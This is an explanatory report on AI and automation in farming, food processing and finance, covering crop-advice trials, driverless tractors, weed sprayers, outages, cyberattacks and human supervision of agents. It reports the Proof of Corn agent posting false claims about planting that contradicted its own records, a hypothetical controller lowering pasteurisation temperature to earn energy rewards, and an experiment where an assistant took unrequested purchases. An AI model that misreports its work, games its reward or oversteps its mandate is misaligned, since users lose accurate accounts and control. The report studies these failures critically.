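Nebraska researcher Nipuna Chamara first entered the competition with AI help in 2024 and finished seventh in yield. In 2025, the system could look up market and weather news and use data from past contests. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that Chamara's team then won the prize for the highest corn yield at one of the sites. The AI had also suggested locking in a price for the corn early because new tariffs were unsettling the market.

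Better data probably helped, but the team had also gained a year of experience, and the weather and competitors had changed. People chose the questions, uploaded the reports and decided what to do with the answers, so both attempts are evidence for AI as an adviser.

### Proof of Corn

The Proof of Corn project set out in January 2026 to show that an AI agent could grow corn, on a plot of about 10,000 square feet in Iowa. The agent, named Fred, used Claude to review the weather, its emails and its task list every six hours. A local farmer planted the seed on 22 May.

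The farmer then wrote to say that planting was complete and to ask about the agent's monitoring equipment. In early and mid-June, the agent repeatedly decided that this message needed an urgent reply. It recorded the delay as a coordination failure and asked for human approval several times, but it never recorded carrying out any action it had proposed. One of its unfinished tasks was to have someone introduce it to the farmer by text message.

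The agent kept posting on social media. On 12 June, three weeks after planting, it announced that it was still keeping the seeds in its truck until the soil warmed. It also claimed to walk the plot every morning. On 14 June, it said that the weather was perfect for planting.

These posts did no damage to the corn. But the posting software ignored the agent's planning records, which correctly showed that planting was over. If the software had been able to order seed or hire a contractor, the same mistake could have led it to pay for a second planting.

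The agent was aiming for a harvest on 8 August. Even a good harvest would be weak evidence that it can farm, because a person did the planting and the agent failed to answer the farmer, which was the simplest part of its job and required no automated machinery.

### Good yields now, poorer soil later

A single season can't reveal damage that builds up over many years. Tzachor and co-authors warn in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* that models optimised for yield can cause unintended social and ecological harm. Soil is an obvious concern because heavy use of a field can raise this year's harvest but reduce later ones.

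Suppose one plan yields 110 units in its first year but wears out the soil, so each harvest is 2% smaller than the last. Another plan protects the soil and yields 105 every year. A system that compares only the next harvest will choose the first plan. After three years, the first plan is still 8.4 units ahead in total, which seems to confirm the choice. After six years, it is 2.1 units behind, and the gap grows each year.

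Resilience can suffer in a similar way. A system might plant only the variety with the highest average yield, which would leave the whole farm exposed to one disease. It might also stop growing cover crops, which protect bare soil between harvests, because they cost money now and their benefits come later.

The argument is sound, but these trials provide little direct evidence that AI systems have damaged soil. They couldn't have detected such damage, because the Dutch tomatoes grew in pots and the Nebraska contest scored each season separately. The trials do show the first step of the argument, that optimising a narrow objective can harm things the objective leaves out. The tangled tomato plants are one example. The ChatGPT plot, which had a high yield but was watered inefficiently, may be another, although a lack of data on irrigation costs could also explain that result.

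In the 2020 greenhouse contest, however, the AI teams used fewer resources than the human growers while producing similar amounts. Their objective included the cost of those resources, which gave them a reason to save. But a farm that pays for its fertiliser often doesn't pay for the pollution when rain washes some of it into a river, so an objective based on the farm's costs would leave that pollution out.

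Farmers can also put this year's income ahead of the soil, especially if they are in debt or rent their land for only a few years. An AI system could help them protect the soil if its objective included soil health and its sensors could measure it. But AI adds the danger that many farms could adopt the same objective at once, before anyone notices what it omits.

Tzachor and co-authors also warn about unreliable or irrelevant data, systems that can't exchange information, and safety and security problems when many farms depend on one platform. The Nebraska test supports the concern about data, because ChatGPT performed worse when important inputs were missing.

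Their proposed remedies include bringing ecologists and rural anthropologists into the design process and giving farmers more control of their data through cooperatives. They also suggest testing systems in "digital sandboxes", simulated environments where mistakes do no real harm. A sandbox would be a good place to catch an irrigation fault like Trigger's, but it would reveal soil damage only if its designers had included soil in the model. Long field trials would therefore still be necessary.

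## Machines in fields, barns and food factories

In the Nebraska and Iowa trials, software gave advice and people drove the machinery. Other AI systems directly steer tractors, spray weeds, milk cows and sort food. Companies publish many figures on the labour and materials these machines save, but there are few independent figures on the hazards the machines miss.

### Tractors without drivers

A driverless tractor finds its position by satellite. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by a metre or more, so a receiver at a known spot nearby measures the error and sends the tractor a correction. This method, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), is accurate to a few centimetres.

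John Deere sells a driverless system for tillage, which loosens the soil. The farmer drives to a field they have already mapped, adjusts the tool, gets out and monitors the work by phone, according to AgriNews (2025). Sixteen cameras watch all sides of the tractor. When the software detects an obstacle, it either continues or alerts the farmer, as AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* explains.

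Few US farms had Deere's autonomy system by late 2025. The company's chief technology officer said the number "would round up to 100" (Reichenberger, 2025, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*). A person still has to drive the tractor between fields, which cancels much of the saving on farms with many small fields.

Morgan (2026) reports in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* that Kentucky farmer Quint Pottinger became the first in the US to plant an entire crop without a driver, in spring 2026. Pottinger checked the cameras and started the tractor by 6 am, and it planted until about midnight. The long days let him use a smaller tractor and an eight-row planter on 2,000 acres. At 10 or 11 acres an hour, the job would take about 11 days of good weather. He still harvested with a driver in the combine.

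Driverless tractors already work thousands of hectares in China, according to TopAgrar's *W Chinach autonomiczne ciągniki pracują już na tysiącach hektarów* (2026). FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) describes an industry report that predicts a more gradual change in Britain, with farmers driving to the field and then switching to autonomous mode. Kits for existing tractors may help, such as the Agco kit described in Mark's *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (2026).

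The best-documented fault is unnecessary stopping. Reichenberger reports that plant debris blowing past the cameras halts Deere's tractors, so experienced users plan routes that run into or with the wind.

Failing to detect a person is much more dangerous. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) points out that farms usually have workers on site and loose security. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an experimental tractor with blind spots at its sides and rear and under its forward sensors. It also notes that cameras and laser scanners can miss partly hidden objects. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) examines a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, and identifies the riskiest moment as when a person approaches unseen from the side while the robot is changing rows.

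*Resource and Response Aware Path Planning for Long-term Autonomy of Ground Robots* (2021) counted the times a small farm robot failed to detect a person or other moving agent nearby. Of 1,406 misses, 15 were within 5 metres in front of the robot, one of them within 2.5 metres. That may be good enough for a slow, light robot, but a tractor planting at 10 km/h covers 5 metres in 1.8 seconds, so it has to detect people from much further away.

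Apparently no one has independently tested how often the driverless tractors now on sale fail to detect a person. An injury-free record on a few farms would not be enough to show how safe they are. If 100 tractors each worked 300 hours without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 10,000 hours, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of causing no injuries in those 30,000 hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

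### Missed weeds and wasted spray

Weed sprayers are much more common and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. John Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras to tell weeds from crops and opens only the nozzles that can reach a weed. John Deere (2025) reports that farmers used it on more than five million acres that year and cut their use of the herbicides that kill growing weeds by nearly 50%. In *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024), the company reported a 59% saving on just over one million acres. The saving depends on how weedy the fields are, and 2025 was a bad year for weeds. In a field trial, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2024) found savings of 28.4% to 62.4%, with weed control comparable to spraying the whole field (*Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*).

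The software estimates the probability that something is a weed, and the farmer chooses how high that estimate must be before the machine sprays. On the 2022 version, the threshold was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity and 0.9 at the lowest. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the sensitivity setting in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*. They marked thousands of weeds in 11 experiments across five states, put blue dye in the herbicide and checked which plants it had reached.

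The sprayer treated 98.0% of pigweeds about 2 cm tall at its highest sensitivity and 48.3% at its lowest. At those rates, it would miss 200 of every 10,000 such weeds at the highest setting and 5,170 at the lowest. Three of the 12 researchers worked for Blue River, the Deere subsidiary that developed the sprayer, but the result at the lowest setting is unfavorable to the product.

The better setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of spraying where there is no weed and *M* the cost of missing one. If the probability of a weed is *p*, spraying wastes (1 − *p*)*F* on average and not spraying costs *pM*. Spraying is therefore worthwhile when

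p > F / (F + M).

A spraying threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if wasting a squirt of herbicide costs nine times as much as missing a weed. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense if it costs two-thirds as much. One pigweed can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds, so missing it is usually far worse than wasting a little herbicide, and even 0.4 may be too high. These ratios assume that the software's probabilities are accurate.

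The same rule explains why a safe tractor stops so often. Suppose a needless stop costs $10 of the farmer's time and society values avoiding a death at $10 million. The tractor should then stop whenever the chance of killing someone by carrying on is more than about one in a million. Cameras can rarely rule out a person with that much confidence, so some stops for blowing debris are necessary for safety. Better sensors can reduce both needless stops and failures to stop for a person, while a higher threshold reduces needless stops but makes those failures more likely.

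A low setting on a sprayer can look like a success at first because the farmer sees the herbicide savings before the effects of the surviving weeds. Pigweeds that survive the first spraying can be too large for the second to kill, and they add seeds to the soil, according to the University of Arkansas' *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*. In a three-year trial, Avent and Norsworthy found about 1,380 surviving pigweeds per hectare at harvest with the lowest setting, compared with 343 with the highest and 268 after whole-field spraying.

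Washington State University (2025) found a similar result with a different sprayer, which detects green plants on bare ground. The sprayer's low setting saved the most herbicide but achieved only 25% weed control, compared with 50–75% for whole-field spraying.

AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) reports that Deere's second-generation sprayer has sharper cameras and also works in wheat, barley and sugar beet. The new sprayer may miss fewer weeds than the 2022 version, but testing that would require another field trial because, as *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* argues, standard image-recognition scores are a poor guide to whether a sprayer is accurate enough to replace whole-field spraying.

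### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years hit the US Midwest during corn planting. Charged particles disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted satellite signals passing through it. Corn rows are usually about 76 cm apart, but according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*, GPS positions were wrong by up to 10 metres.

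Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) write in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* that farmers reported losing accurate guidance for about four hours that afternoon and evening, with some problems over the next two days. A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media that tractors were standing idle at the ends of the field (*Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*).

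These tractors generally had drivers, but many drivers could no longer plant without GPS guidance. Older planters have row markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Griffin (2024) explains in *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* that GPS made the markers unnecessary and allowed much wider planters. One Minnesota farmer's John Deere has no manual switch for planting, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026).

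Some farmers could switch to another correction signal. Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers* reports that a Deere dealer advised customers to turn off RTK and use satellite corrections instead. Griffin and colleagues cite reports that RTK systems with a single radio tower were more vulnerable than those with a network of towers. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* says the company's newest receivers kept working because they track about 40 satellites and can discard bad signals.

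Other farmers could steer by hand and accept crooked rows, but this wasted seed because planters without GPS could not automatically shut off individual rows over ground they had already sown. Steering by hand could also cause trouble later, because other machines may follow the recorded position of each row. The only other choice was to wait. Many farmers first lost time looking for a mechanical fault.

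The cost of waiting depended on how soon a farm could catch up. Griffin and colleagues assume that a 12-row planter covers 15.9 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage delays 63.6 acres. If an Illinois farm plants those acres a week late, it loses about 4% of a normal yield of 203 bushels an acre:

63.6 × 203 × 0.04 ≈ 516 bushels,

or about $2,100 at $4 a bushel. If it plants them three weeks late, it loses 24% of the yield, or $12,400.

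For 12 Midwestern states, the estimated loss ranges from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. The "billion dollars" in MPR's headline is close to Griffin's $988 million scenario, which assumes that 75% of the farms using guidance lost it and planted two weeks late. Nobody knows the true share. At the time, AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* reported scattered delays but no major disruption, and some fields were too wet to plant anyway, so the lower half of the range seems more plausible. Even the highest estimate is less than five bushels an acre when spread over all US corn.

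A driverless tractor in a storm like this needs to recognise that its position is unreliable and stop, because nobody is aboard to take the wheel. Cameras could eventually replace some satellite guidance. Hexagon plans to sell a system in 2027 that steers between rows of vines or trees without satellites, according to *Hexagon targets satellite blind spots with vision-based vineyard steering* (Morrison, 2026). An unplanted cornfield, though, has no rows for such a system to follow. MPR News reports no widespread upgrades since the 2024 storm.

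### Milking and health alerts

Dairy farms began using robots much earlier. Dutch farms installed the first commercial milking robots in 1992, and farms around the world now use tens of thousands of them.

A cow walks into a milking robot's stall, usually to get feed, and the machine reads an electronic tag on her collar or ear. If it milked her recently, it lets her out. Otherwise, an arm cleans her teats, finds them with a camera or laser and attaches the milking cups. Sensors measure the milk's flow, colour and electrical conductivity. The software compares the results with the cow's history and can send abnormal milk to a separate container. Automatic feeders use the same kind of tag to give each cow her own ration.

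One important alert is for mastitis, an udder infection that often makes milk conduct electricity better. Researchers commonly aim to detect at least 80% of cases and correctly clear at least 99% of healthy milkings. Because healthy milkings vastly outnumber new infections, a system that meets both targets can still raise many false alerts.

Suppose a herd of 100 cows has 250 milkings a day and 30 cases of mastitis a year. A system that just meets the target catches 24 of those cases but also raises about 2.5 false alerts a day. That is about 912 false alerts a year, or 38 for every case it catches. The farmer will waste a lot of time if he examines a cow after every alert, but will miss sick cows if he stops checking.

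The software could wait for two abnormal milkings in a row before sending an alert, which would reduce false alerts but delay treatment. The reduction would be smaller than expected, because a healthy cow with unusual milk may trigger an alert at every milking. Products are also hard to compare, because a system looks more accurate if its tester counts alerts several days early or late as correct.

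A milking robot has to keep milk from cows on antibiotics out of the main tank. If a treated cow has lost her tag, or someone forgot to record the treatment, her milk can contaminate the whole tank. Dairies test milk for antibiotic residues partly for this reason. A ransomware attack can also cut a farmer off from the herd's health records while the cows still need milking.

### Sorting food

Food companies routinely use optical sorters for rice, nuts and frozen vegetables. The food passes cameras at high speed, software classifies each piece, and a jet of air knocks out anything that looks wrong. Newer sorters learn from labelled images, while older ones follow rules about colour and shape.

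The threshold on a food sorter involves the same trade-off as on a weed sprayer. A stricter setting removes more stones and mouldy nuts but also throws away more good food. The air jet that removes a bad piece can also take good pieces with it.

A second sorter helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose 100 stones enter a line of beans and each sorter catches 95% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the two miss an average of 0.25 stones. But if the first misses the five stones that are the colour of beans, an identical second sorter will probably miss all five. An X-ray machine is more likely to catch them because stones are denser than beans, although it can miss low-density plastic.

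Factories test their contaminant detectors by sending known pieces of metal, glass or plastic through them. They seldom publish the results, and vendors choose the materials for their own demonstrations. Without independent tests on ordinary production lines, outsiders can't tell how many contaminants the detectors miss. There are also few figures on how many factories let machine-learning software control cooking or pasteurisation.

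### Why pasteurisation needs a fixed limit

Sorting can't remove bacteria, so food factories rely on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A factory lists what could make its food dangerous, finds the steps where it can control each hazard and sets a measurable critical limit for each step. Staff or instruments monitor the limits, and the factory decides in advance what to do if the process crosses one.

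A common minimum for milk is 72 °C for 15 seconds. A pump pushes hot milk through a holding tube long enough to keep it there for the required time, and a thermometer measures the temperature. If the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back for reheating.

A learned controller could adjust how milk is heated to save energy or avoid a cooked taste, but it should not be able to change the minimum temperature, because its usual measurements don't show when the milk becomes unsafe. Slightly cooler milk looks the same and costs less to heat, while laboratory tests for bacteria can take days. A controller that learned from energy bills would therefore keep getting rewards for lowering the temperature.

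Small changes matter a great deal. Suppose that 15 seconds at 72 °C leaves one bacterium in a million alive, which is six tenfold reductions, and that bacteria die ten times more slowly for every 7 °C that the milk is cooler. At 70 °C, the same 15 seconds achieves only

6 × 10^(−2/7) ≈ 3.1

tenfold reductions, so about one bacterium in 1,300 survives. A drop of 2 °C has left nearly 800 times as many alive.

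The learned controller can safely choose a target temperature, such as one between 73 and 76 °C, while separate equipment checks the milk and operates the valve. This protects against bad decisions by the controller, but not against a faulty thermometer. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too high, the factory can sell underheated milk even though its records look correct, so dairies check the thermometer against a second one.

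A critical limit also protects only against the hazard it was designed for. In 2000 a power cut at a Snow Brand dairy factory in Japan left milk warm for hours, and bacteria in it produced a toxin. Later heating killed the bacteria but did not destroy the toxin, and more than 13,000 people fell ill. A controller that kept perfectly to the pasteurisation limit would not have prevented the outbreak. Preventing it required a separate limit on how long milk could stay warm before processing.

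## Attacks and outages that reach many users at once

The power cut at Snow Brand's factory spoiled one company's milk. When many businesses depend on the same supplier, one fault there can stop them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. AI systems add another shared dependency, and they can also leave fewer people who know how to do the work by hand.

### Ten firms on one provider

If ten payment companies are each out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which is practically never. If every fault comes from a cloud provider they all use (a company that rents out computing in its data centres), they are all down together 1% of the time. Each company is equally reliable in both cases, but a customer whose card fails can switch to another company's card only if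 the faults are independent.

Real firms have faults of both kinds. Let *p* be the share of time that each firm is down and β the fraction of that downtime due to the shared provider. The chance that all *n* firms are down is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01, *n* = 10 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible. A provider that causes a tenth of each firm's downtime therefore causes almost all of the downtime that affects every firm at once, which is nearly nine hours a year.

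Using two providers greatly reduces the time when all firms lose service at once. If ten firms are split evenly between two providers, and each provider is independently down 1% of the time, all ten firms lose their provider together for about 53 minutes a year. Exactly one provider is down almost 2% of the time, but customers of the affected firms can then turn to the other five if those firms can handle the extra demand.

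Firms still have good reason to share a provider, because a large cloud company may be much more reliable than anything a small firm could run itself. If moving to the cloud cuts each firm's downtime from 1% to 0.1%, every customer gets better service, but the ten firms now fail together for about nine hours a year. No single firm has much reason to pay to prevent these shared outages, because most of the harm comes from the other firms failing at the same time.

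The formula also assumes that faults happen by chance, but an attacker can choose the worst moment and target a system and its backup on the same day.

### What businesses share

On 20 October 2026, a power fault disrupted Google Cloud's London data centres. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports that the outage affected card payments and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut, and that users also reported problems at Lloyds and HSBC. The outage lasted seven hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 Google products, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). ING Germany had trouble with its app around the same time but found no sign of a link to an outside supplier, so its problems may have been unrelated.

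Many trading agents can also depend on the same AI model. If the company that runs the model has an outage, all of those agents stop making decisions, but their owners still hold whatever the agents bought. An order to sell if the price falls below a certain level will still work only if the agent has already placed it with the broker. If a new version of the model misreads a common data feed, thousands of agents could keep working while all making the same mistake, which would be harder to notice than an outage.

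Software updates can reach many users at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at banks and airlines. Criminals used the same route in July 2021 to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, through Kaseya's remote-management software. The attack disabled the tills at the Swedish grocery chain Coop, which closed most of its roughly 800 shops.

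Many farms use equipment from the same manufacturers, and these machines increasingly depend on remote services. In 2022, Russian troops took machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, and CNN reported that the thieves could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. An attacker who gained the same control could lock working tractors at planting time. Researchers writing in The Conversation warn that criminals could also shut down networks of soil-monitoring robots or tamper with weed-detecting machines. They give no example of an attack on farm robots, but they count at least 40 malware and ransomware attacks on US food manufacturers, processors and packagers in 2021.

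### JBS, 2021

The best known of those attacks hit JBS, the world's largest meat producer. JBS USA (2021) said it discovered on 30 May that attackers had reached servers supporting its operations in North America and Australia. The company shut down its systems to contain the damage. All its US beef plants closed. According to SupplyChainBrain, they accounted for almost a quarter of American supplies.

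Analysts quoted in Farm Policy News' *JBS Systems Coming Back Online After Ransomware Attack* (2021) expected even one lost day to significantly affect wholesale beef prices. But every plant was running again by Thursday, sooner than some buyers had expected (Polansek, 2021). JBS USA credited encrypted backups that the attackers had not infected. It estimated that it had lost less than one day's production and expected to make that up by the end of the following week. The company also paid a ransom worth $11 million, according to Reuters' *Meatpacker JBS says it paid equivalent of $11 million in ransomware attack* (2021).

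IBISWorld's *Where's the Beef?* cites government figures showing that US cattle slaughter fell 22% that week, though the Memorial Day holiday on 31 May probably explains part of the drop. It also reports that live cattle became cheaper because farmers had cattle ready and fewer plants to take them, while distributors and retailers paid more for meat. The closure was short enough that meat already in warehouses and shops covered most of the gap.

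### United Natural Foods, 2025

United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the US chain Whole Foods, found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down. Claims Journal (2025) reports that some store shelves ran out of ice cream, bread and other goods. The company went back to processing orders by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Electronic ordering returned on 16 June and the core systems by 26 June, three weeks after the discovery. CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods loses up to $400M in sales after cyberattack* (2025) reports up to $400 million in lost sales, $20 million spent on manual workarounds and $5 million on repairs and outside experts. Some food spoiled while shops had shortages.

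United Natural Foods still had its warehouses and the food in them, but it had lost an easy way to work out which of about 250,000 products should go to which of 30,000 customer locations. Doing this manually was slow, but it kept much of the business running. The company sold about $31 billion of goods in its 2024 financial year, or roughly $1.8 billion every three weeks, so a loss of $400 million suggests that it kept more than three-quarters of its normal sales.

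In both attacks, criminals broke into ordinary business computers. AI didn't fail in either case, and the same thing could have happened if people had made every ordering decision. But the attacks show that food stops moving when the software that directs it stops. AI-based ordering depends on the same networks, so better forecasts wouldn't help a distributor that can't receive orders.

The attack on United Natural Foods was one of several that spring. One stopped British customers from ordering on Marks & Spencer's website for more than six weeks, and another left some Co-op grocery shelves empty (Fortune, 2025).

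### How thieves used Binance's AI tool

An AI tool played a part in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The thieves had prepared for five months. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes how they infected one engineer's computer in June and later reached another engineer through a fake recruitment process. On 20 October, they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets, which hold the cryptocurrency. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty some of the wallets.

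People, not the AI tool, planned and directed this attack. The tool mattered because of what it could access. Companies connect internal assistants to many systems to make them useful, and an attacker who takes over such an assistant may gain access to all of them. An agent service that can trade from thousands of customers' accounts would be an attractive target for the same reason.

Binance had noticed the first infection in June and replaced the engineer's computer and passwords, but by then the attackers had learned whom he worked with. In the final theft, 233 million tokens of the currency XRP left five wallets within four minutes. A person who had to investigate an alert before stopping the transfers would probably have been too late.

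### The Bank of England's November 2026 record

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, discussed shared suppliers on 19 November 2026. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites the recent Google Cloud and Microsoft outages as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms. The committee expects wider use of AI to deepen these dependencies and create new ones. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

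A flaw in widely used software has a similar effect, because it exposes every firm that has installed the software. The committee expects freely downloadable AI models to help attackers find and exploit such flaws faster. It also expects AI to help defenders fix them, so whether attackers or defenders benefit more will depend partly on how quickly firms install the fixes.

The committee is less worried about how financial firms use agents today. It judged that agents still had a limited role in the financial system's most important functions, but that safeguards needed to keep pace as firms gave them more authority. It also discussed agents that act for bank customers, which could move money in response to the same news even if each one did what its owner wanted. If 100,000 agents each move £5,000 from one bank to another with a better interest rate, the first bank loses £500 million of deposits,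 perhaps in an afternoon. A bank also needs to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, or it may have to block harmless agents along with a faulty one. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

The committee believes direct supervision of critical suppliers will address only some of the risks from frontier AI. It wants firms to be able to restore data from backups that nobody can alter, rebuild important systems from scratch, or switch to separate ones. The Bank is also working with the industry to identify the minimum payment and market activities that must continue during a severe disruption. The committee does not expect these measures to prevent every interruption.

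### How long buffers last

Stock gives a shop time, and even a partial delivery service stretches that time considerably. If a shop holds *S* days of sales and still receives a fraction *m* of its normal deliveries, its shelves last about

S / (1 − m) days.

If the shop has enough stock to last four days without deliveries, it can last ten days when the distributor manages 60% of normal deliveries by hand. That is almost as long as United Natural Foods was without electronic ordering. This assumes that the deliveries match what customers want and that the food keeps, so it fits tinned soup better than fresh bread.

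Good replenishment software reduces this buffer on purpose, since holding less stock saves money and can reduce waste. In the example, cutting the shop's stock from four days to three would shorten its protection from ten days to seven and a half. A system that learns from ordinary months will tend to cut too far, because the saving appears in the accounts every month but the smaller buffer does harm only during a disruption.

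Cash reserves cover losses but don't restore a service. Binance promised to cover all customer losses and said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). About $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. But even a well-funded bank can't process card payments while its computers are down, so its customers need banknotes or a card from a bank that uses different systems.

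A backup supplier helps only if it has spare capacity. Suppose a meat company that provides 25% of a country's beef closes while its competitors are running at 90% of capacity. The competitors normally supply the other 75% and could raise that to 75/0.9 ≈ 83%, which would replace only a third of the missing beef. The backup also has to run on separate systems. If two distributors use the same ordering software, one failure may stop both from taking orders.

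Working manually requires people who still know how and tools that allow it. Workers can write orders on paper if they have an up-to-date list of customers and products outside the failed system. Skill alone was not enough for the Minnesota corn grower whose planter had no manual switch during the 2024 solar storm.

### Crop futures and food prices

Financial trouble could also affect food through crop futures, which are contracts that set a price now for grain to be delivered later. Automated trading is common in these markets, and grain merchants base their offers to farmers on futures prices.

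A brief crash in grain futures would probably do little harm to shoppers, because bakers and supermarkets don't change their prices that quickly. US exchanges also limit how far these futures can move in a day. If corn futures fall 5% from $4 a bushel for an hour, a farmer who sells 5,000 bushels during that hour loses $1,000, and the buyer gains it.

A longer shock is more worrying. Ing-Haw Cheng, Andrei Kirilenko and Wei Xiong found that financial traders cut their holdings of commodity futures as fear in the stock market rose during the 2008 crisis. Producers who had relied on those traders to insure them against falling prices had to take back some of the risk. Ke Tang and Wei Xiong found that in the early 2000s, the prices of commodities in popular investment indices began to move more closely with oil prices than those of other commodities did. Both findings suggest that investors can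 spread shocks from one market to another, and a program that sells everything when volatility rises could spread them faster.

The evidence that investors caused the 2007–08 surge in food prices is much weaker. Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders found little sign that purchases by index funds drove up crop prices. Prices also soared for crops outside the main indices, such as rice. Government export bans and demand for biofuel are other possible explanations. If investors had pushed grain above the price that millers and livestock farmers would pay, unsold grain should have piled up, but stocks were low.

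That last argument is not conclusive, because people cut back very little on staple foods when prices rise. If a 10% price rise reduces consumption by 0.5%, about two days' worth of grain would go unsold over a year, which is easy to miss in official estimates of stocks.

A sharp rise in futures prices can also use up the cash of companies that move grain. A merchant who owns a million bushels may sell futures to protect against a falling price. If the price rises by $1 a bushel, the merchant has to deposit about $1 million to cover the loss on the futures. The grain has gained as much in value, but the merchant doesn't receive that money until the grain is sold. In 2008, some US grain merchants limited their advance purchases from farmers because these deposits were draining their cash.

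Even a lasting rise in crop prices has a limited effect on shoppers in rich countries. If farm products make up 15% of the price of food, roughly the US figure, a 10% rise in crop prices adds 1.5% to the grocery bill when other costs stay the same. Families who buy mostly grain or flour would pay nearly 10% more. The studies of 2008 predate trading by language-model agents, and there is no good evidence yet that AI trading has raised food prices. A lasting sell-off or price spike that drains merchants' cash is a more plausible danger than a flash crash, and poor countries that import much of their grain would have the least protection.

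## What human supervisors catch and miss

In tests, people who can overrule an AI system catch errors, especially when they have information the system lacks. But they also approve many bad actions and overrule many good ones.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can approve each action in advance, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Robinhood's app asks for approval by default. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price most products at the online retailer Zalando while managers watch and can override them. A grower can review heating decisions afterwards by checking last week's heating against the gas bill.

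Requiring a supervisor to approve each action could in principle stop every bad one, but it takes the most time. Approving 1,000 decisions at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people can approve everything an agent does. Watching the agent takes less effort but works only if the supervisor notices the problem soon enough.

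Reviewing past decisions is a good way to find faults that repeat, though it can't undo a completed trade. If 1% of decisions are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One bad decision may be enough to reveal a broken sensor or a wrong price.

### More alerts than anyone can check

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are bad. An alarm catches 9 of the 10 and also flags 5% of the good decisions, or about 50. That makes 59 alerts. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer can check 30 in a working day. If nothing shows which alerts are more serious, those 30 will include an average of

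9 × 30/59 ≈ 4.6

bad decisions. The reviewer therefore stops between four and five of the ten, even without making a single mistake.

The alarm still helps a lot, because 30 decisions picked at random would include only 0.3 bad ones on average. The best way to improve it is to reduce false alerts. With 21 false alerts instead of 50, the reviewer could check every alert and stop nine bad decisions. If the alarm caught all ten bad decisions but still raised 50 false alerts, the number stopped would increase to only five.

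Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve 40% of the bad decisions they check, they stop fewer than three a day.

### What people approve

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third let the assistant buy $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass.

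Some of these approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the figure is still 32%. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action and had no real money at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. This group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve each action. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement.

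Repetition seems to make people less careful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, particularly under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers could deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

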